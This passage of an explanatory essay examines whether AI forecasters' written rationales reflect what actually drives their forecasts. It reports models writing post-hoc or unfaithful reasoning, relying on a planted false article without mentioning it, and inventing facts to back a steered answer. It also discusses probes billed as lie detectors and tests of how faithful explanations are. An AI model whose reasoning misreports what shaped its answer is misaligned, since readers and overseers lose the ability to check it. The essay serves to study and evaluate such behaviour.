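The figure could also be too low. If "most members favour a cut" becomes "few members favour a cut", the argument reverses but the wording score barely changes. If the text changes for a reason unrelated to the missing article, the comparison still counts as faithful. The other 77% of comparisons therefore don't show that the explanation described the article's influence. A more informative test would have graders check whether the original reasoning used the article's content and whether the new reasoning still did.

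Removing articles one at a time can also miss influence. If two articles report the committee majority, removing only one may not change the forecast. The measure also excludes the answer itself, so it would show no change if a model switched from one courthouse to another with the same confidence.

### Inserting a false article

In a second test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write one misleading article for each of 489 questions and added it to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then also judged whether the reasoning mentioned the article and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected it.

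| What the model did | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Adopted the false evidence and cited it | 81.2% |
| Mentioned the article but resisted it | 14.7% |
| Adopted the false evidence without mentioning it | 2.5% |
| Neither adopted nor mentioned it | 1.6% |

The model was easy to mislead, but its reasoning usually named the source it had used. A reader could therefore have found the false article and checked it, which would not have been possible from the number alone.

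These shares slightly understate how often the model's texts left out the article. The model ran three times on each question, and a question counted as "cited" if any of the three texts mentioned the article. Among individual texts from runs in which the model adopted the false evidence, 3.8% did not mention the article. The 3.8% figure is the relevant one for someone who runs the system once.

The two tests measured different things, so their results don't show that the model hides real evidence ten times as often as false evidence. The removal test checked for any unusual change in wording, while the insertion test checked for a mention. The false articles were also written to be important to the forecast, so they probably stood out more than an ordinary news summary. A mention also doesn't show how much an article affected the forecast. A rationale might cite five articles as if they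 counted equally when one moved the forecast by 20 points and the others had no effect.

### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every piece of the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from these numbers without changing the model.

Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes on activations recorded while Eternis-Forecaster 8B answered questions with known outcomes. They labelled each answer right or wrong, and the probes learned which patterns in the activations went with right answers. For a new forecast, a probe outputs the probability that the model's answer will be correct.

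The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about nine points for the stated figures and four for the probe. The probe improved calibration similarly in two models from another family, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special training for the forecasting task.

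This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.756 against 0.758). Its advantage was in the scale of its numbers, and a developer can often correct the scale of stated confidence by fitting a curve to past forecasts. In the study's test on mathematics problems, stated confidence corrected this way was slightly better calibrated than the probe.

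Sarfati and colleagues then used a probe, which they call a "lie detector", on the removal and insertion tests, 1,792 cases in all. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the model's stated confidence in 83.6% of cases. The sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.22 for shifts in confidence and wording in the removal test. In the 107 cases where the wording hadn't changed, the probe's output and the stated confidence still moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

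That name is an overstatement. The probe estimates how likely the answer is to be right, which the model also states at the end, so the two should be correlated. The wording score has no such connection to confidence. The 84% also needs a baseline, because if three quarters of the changes had lowered the model's confidence, always guessing "down" would have been right 75% of the time.

A more basic limit is that the probe doesn't identify the evidence that changed the forecast. The evaluator can already tell that the forecast moved by comparing the two stated numbers, and the probe suggests only that something inside the model moved as well. In the Norland case, it might show that the system's internal confidence fell in May, but it couldn't show whether the committee or the market price caused the drop.

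The probe's shifts were also smaller in the 107 silent cases than in other cases with the same change in stated confidence (0.065 against 0.088). Sarfati and colleagues take this to mean that the model processes the silent cases differently. But we would also expect smaller shifts if more of the silent cases came from random variation in the stated number.

Outside evaluators often can't use probes at all, because they need access to a model's activations. Companies rarely give that for their best models.

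### Answering without reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its reasoning. They took a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family and inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, so that the model had to answer immediately. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning.

The model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the 302 test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets based on Al Jazeera news. Its average confidence on each test question was also similar with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

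The 67% may understate how much the model had settled in advance, because normal runs don't always agree with each other. Even at the study's least random setting, the 8B model gave its most common answer in only 66% of runs. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the immediate answer may match the usual answer about as often as another run with full reasoning would.

Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by 1.9 percentage points, and by less on the other two sets. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 72% of the time and the right one 4% of the time. The rest of the time it switched to a different wrong answer. Sarfati and colleagues could therefore let the model skip its reasoning on questions where one immediate answer clearly dominated. This cut the text it generated by 30–47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

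The stable confidence matters most to a reader. If the model gives 70% with or without its three paragraphs of argument, the paragraphs may have had little effect on the forecast.

But forced answering shows only that the model didn't need the reasoning to reach its answer, not that the reasoning played no part when the model did write it. Someone can guess that 17 × 6 is about 100, then work it out and get 102. If asked whether the product exceeds 90, she would say yes both times, but her second answer would come from the working. To show that the reasoning had no influence, researchers would have to change it and see whether the answer stayed the same.

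The questions may also need less reasoning than most forecasts do. The 8B model was right 86–94% of the time when its articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26–33% of the time when they didn't. So much of the task is finding a name in the news, which a model can do while reading the prompt. But a model forecasting a Norland rate cut has to combine a base rate, a deadline and the views of a committee, because no article states the answer.

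Another reason for caution is that the authors work at companies with an interest in the results. Goodfire develops tools for inspecting the inside of AI models, and Eternis built the two forecasters. Goodfire's AI research agent, Silico, ran the experiments largely by itself, with feedback from people who then reviewed the designs, code and results. The findings may well be right, but researchers with no product involved need to replicate them, preferably on a larger model and on yes-or-no questions.

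### Early commitment on other tasks

Other studies from 2026 find that models often settle on an answer before they finish reasoning, or even before they start. How often this happens depends on the task.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At regular points in each model's reasoning, they tried to predict its final answer by reading its activations with a probe, making it answer immediately, and having a second AI read the text so far. If the first two methods can identify the answer long before the third can, the model is still writing as if undecided after it has settled on an answer.

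On MMLU-Redux, a test of mostly recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the AI reading the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The paper measures how differently accuracy grows for the probe and for the AI reading the text, and a value near 0 means that they improve in step. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS's scores were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227, so it may have settled on its answers early for some of the science questions too.

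Boppana and colleagues found that models backtracked or reported a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe's estimate also shifted a lot, so such passages seem to reflect real uncertainty about the question. Results were less consistent on whether the shift came at the same point as the passage.

These results fit those of Sarfati and colleagues, but the two papers aren't fully independent, since most of the researchers work at Goodfire and two worked on both.

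Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four kinds of two-choice question, using a probe to predict each model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason. The probe's AUC was at least 0.98, close to perfect, on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic problems. Reasoning also helped most on the logic problems, where it raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90%.

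Cox and colleagues then changed the activations directly. Pushing them in the direction that the probe associated with "yes" or "no" often reversed the model's answer, more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction did. The model sometimes produced made-up facts that supported its new answer. For example, it normally reasoned correctly about a sentence on Lionel Messi, but after the push it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that.

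An invented fact in a rationale may result from an answer the model had already reached. If so, a reader who checks the rationale and corrects the fact won't necessarily change the forecast. The experiment can't establish how often this happens naturally, because the researchers kept pushing the model while it wrote its reasoning, which may have distorted the reasoning as well as the answer.

The same study shows that a model can reach an answer without its written reasoning and still be influenced by that reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with an ellipsis, it changed its answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a misleading mistake, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, where reasoning helped accuracy least.

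Written reasoning can influence numerical forecasts too. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model that reasons about past measurements, such as wind data, before it predicts the next ones. The researchers replaced its reasoning with text about a different series, or reversed its main conclusions, for example by turning a rising trend into a falling one. The forecasts became less accurate on all three datasets tested.

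Nobody can say in advance whether a forecast question is more like recall or hard science. Boppana and colleagues found that the largest model in the DeepSeek-R1 family settled on answers to the same recall questions much earlier than the smaller ones did. As models improve, they may be able to answer more forecast questions immediately. But many current systems search for news while they reason, and their forecasts can't fully reflect an article until they have read it. If a system settles on 70% before it searches and then looks for reasons to support that number, its explanation would still be unfaithful.

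### Does written reasoning make AI forecasts more accurate?

If reasoning improves forecasts, it must affect at least some of the numbers. The evidence depends heavily on whether developers trained the model to reason or merely asked it to.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench. The control prompt asked only for a probability. The others added an instruction, such as to reason step by step, to start from a base rate or to imagine that the forecast had failed. Four models from 2024, none trained to reason at length, answered every question without being given any news.

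The table shows how some of the prompts changed the average Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements. For comparison, the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from a base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
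| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two differed from the control by more than chance after a correction for the number of prompts. A simpler analysis also favoured the first two and a prompt called "Step-Back", but not plain step-by-step reasoning.

The step-by-step result is weak evidence of no effect. Its standard error was about 0.005, so before any correction the data are consistent with an improvement from zero to about 0.02. An improvement of 0.02 would be worth having because it is roughly a tenth of these models' scores.

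The Bayesian prompt made the forecasts worse, even though Bayesian reasoning is a respectable method. With this prompt, the average forecast was 19.9 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the control. The models became more decisive without the knowledge to justify it. A Bayesian rationale might well look more rigorous to a reader.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the better prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No combination reliably helped. Combining the base-rate and step-by-step instructions changed the score by 0.000. A prompt that experienced human forecasters had written for ForecastBench worsened the score by 0.023. The prompt's instructions were to give odds, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final figure.

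Reasoning improves accuracy more in models trained to reason. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a study of predictions about research ideas, found that the reasoning version of Qwen3 was about five percentage points more accurate than the standard version. GPT-5 improved with every increase in its reasoning budget, but by less each time. Telling Llama 3.1, an older model without such training, to reason before answering lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%.

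Even that pattern doesn't always hold. On a second test set from other researchers, Llama 3.1 scored 36.3% with reasoning and 12.8% without it. On the same set, a version of Qwen3 trained to answer directly scored 63.4%, while four versions trained to reason scored between 56.5% and 67.5%. A model can learn to predict fairly well without writing out its reasoning first.

Metaculus' contest provides the best evidence on recent models, because the version with more reasoning did better in all eight pairs. Differences between the tests may explain why the Eternis model gained only 1.9 points. The Metaculus bots were much more capable, and their questions required well-judged probabilities. The contest also compared more reasoning with less, while the Eternis test compared reasoning with none, on questions whose answers were often either in the articles or impossible to work out. Extra reasoning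 could improve a probability without changing which outcome a model rates most likely, and the Eternis accuracy figure would not reflect that.

None of these studies shows that the rationale a reader sees is what helped, because the benefit may come from hidden reasoning.

Developers still prescribe a style of argument. Ye and colleagues prompt the model in their system to list the drivers for and against each outcome, consider what would have to be true for the forecast to be wrong, and move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies. These instructions may help, and they make the text easier to check. But the model will write a paragraph on how the forecast could be wrong whether or not that possibility affected the number.

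### Can the tests of faithfulness be trusted?

Sarfati and colleagues took the design of their removal and insertion tests from *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*, a 2026 paper by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva. The title is an objection to much of this field. In the subtitle, they call the work an evaluation "with ground truth", meaning cases in which the true reason for an answer is known.

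Researchers usually can't look up why a model gave an answer, so they can't check whether a test of faithfulness gives the right result. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, got around this by planting the reason for the answer themselves.

One test of faithfulness metrics uses a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and two altered versions of a model. One version treats Berlin as the capital of France, and the other treats London as the capital. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first version but not for the second. For the first version, a good metric should score this explanation higher than the one that cites London. Random guessing would pick the right explanation half the time.

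Zaman and Srivastava tried seven metrics on two small models and four tasks, including fact-checking and counting objects. No metric beat chance in every test. The most reliable one, which rewords the reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same, was clearly better than chance in five of eight tests. Early answering, which cuts the reasoning short and is similar to forced answering, was correct 75% of the time in one test and 29% in another.

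Some of the worst results occur simply because several metrics give only a yes or a no, so they often give both explanations the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. A metric that inserts random words into the question scored 0% everywhere because random words rarely change an answer, so it almost never had anything to detect. The test by Sarfati and colleagues avoids that problem because it inserts a whole false article, which changes the forecast most of the time.

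The benchmark also has weaknesses. Zaman and Srivastava mostly planted the new facts by adding text to the prompt, and checks suggest this often failed on one of the four tasks. They also wrote most of the explanations themselves instead of using the models' explanations. Their results justify doubt about any single faithfulness score but don't prove all such tests are useless.

The findings that survive are the ones about what the model did. Claims about why it did it are less secure.

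| Finding from Sarfati and colleagues | What survives the objection | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast moved after the removal of an article, but the wording didn't, in 107 of 460 cases | Similar wording can accompany a different number | That 23% of the reasoning was unfaithful, or that the other 77% was faithful |
| The model adopted and cited a false article on 81.2% of questions | The model is easy to mislead, and its text usually names the source | That the text reports how much the source mattered |
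| Its answer without reasoning matched its usual answer on 67% of questions | The model can often reach its answer without the written argument | That the argument had no effect when the model wrote it |
| A probe matched the direction of change in about 84% of cases | The activations contain information about the model's confidence | That the probe can tell a true explanation from a false one |

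The clearest evidence of an omission comes from the cases in the insertion test where a model relies on a false article and never mentions it. The explanation then leaves out something the reader needed to know. There were only 12 such questions, though, and an AI judge identified them.

### Testing what a rationale implies about new evidence

An evaluator can avoid part of this dispute by asking a narrower question, which is whether the explanation agrees with what the model does on related inputs. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a model's description of itself as faithful if it meets this condition, in *Position*, which argues for training models to be consistent. The evaluator can check this without knowing what happens inside the model, and it is close to what a reader of forecasts wants to know.

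For the Norland forecast, the evaluator first asks the system how its 70% estimate would change under several conditions. The system might predict a fall to 50% if most of the committee opposed a cut, a fall to 40% if inflation rose above 3%, and no change if the market price moved. She then starts fresh runs, changes one piece of evidence in each, and compares the new forecasts with the system's predictions.

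Suppose the forecast falls only to 68% when the minutes show a majority against a cut, but falls to 52% when the market price drops from 70% to 50%. The rationale was then wrong about how both the committee and the market affected the forecast, and she has learned this without using a probe or scoring the wording. She should also test an irrelevant change, such as a reworded headline, to see how much the forecast moves when nothing important has happened.

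She needs enough runs to separate the effect from chance. If the forecast has a standard deviation of five points from run to run, the difference between two averages of three runs each has a standard error of 4.1 points. With ten runs each, it is 2.2 points, and with 30 it is 1.3. A shift of five points would be hard to detect with three runs each but clear with 30.

The test can still mislead. A system with web search may find the real minutes and disregard the altered ones, so the evaluator has to control everything the system reads, which usually requires the developer's help. A system may also react to two changes together in a way that can't be predicted from its reaction to each one alone. And it could predict its own forecasts well while giving the wrong reasons for them, just as people can know they will be irritable tomorrow but be wrong about why. That last failure matters little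 to a reader who mainly wants to know what the next inflation report will do to the forecast, but a developer trying to repair the system would still need to find the real cause.
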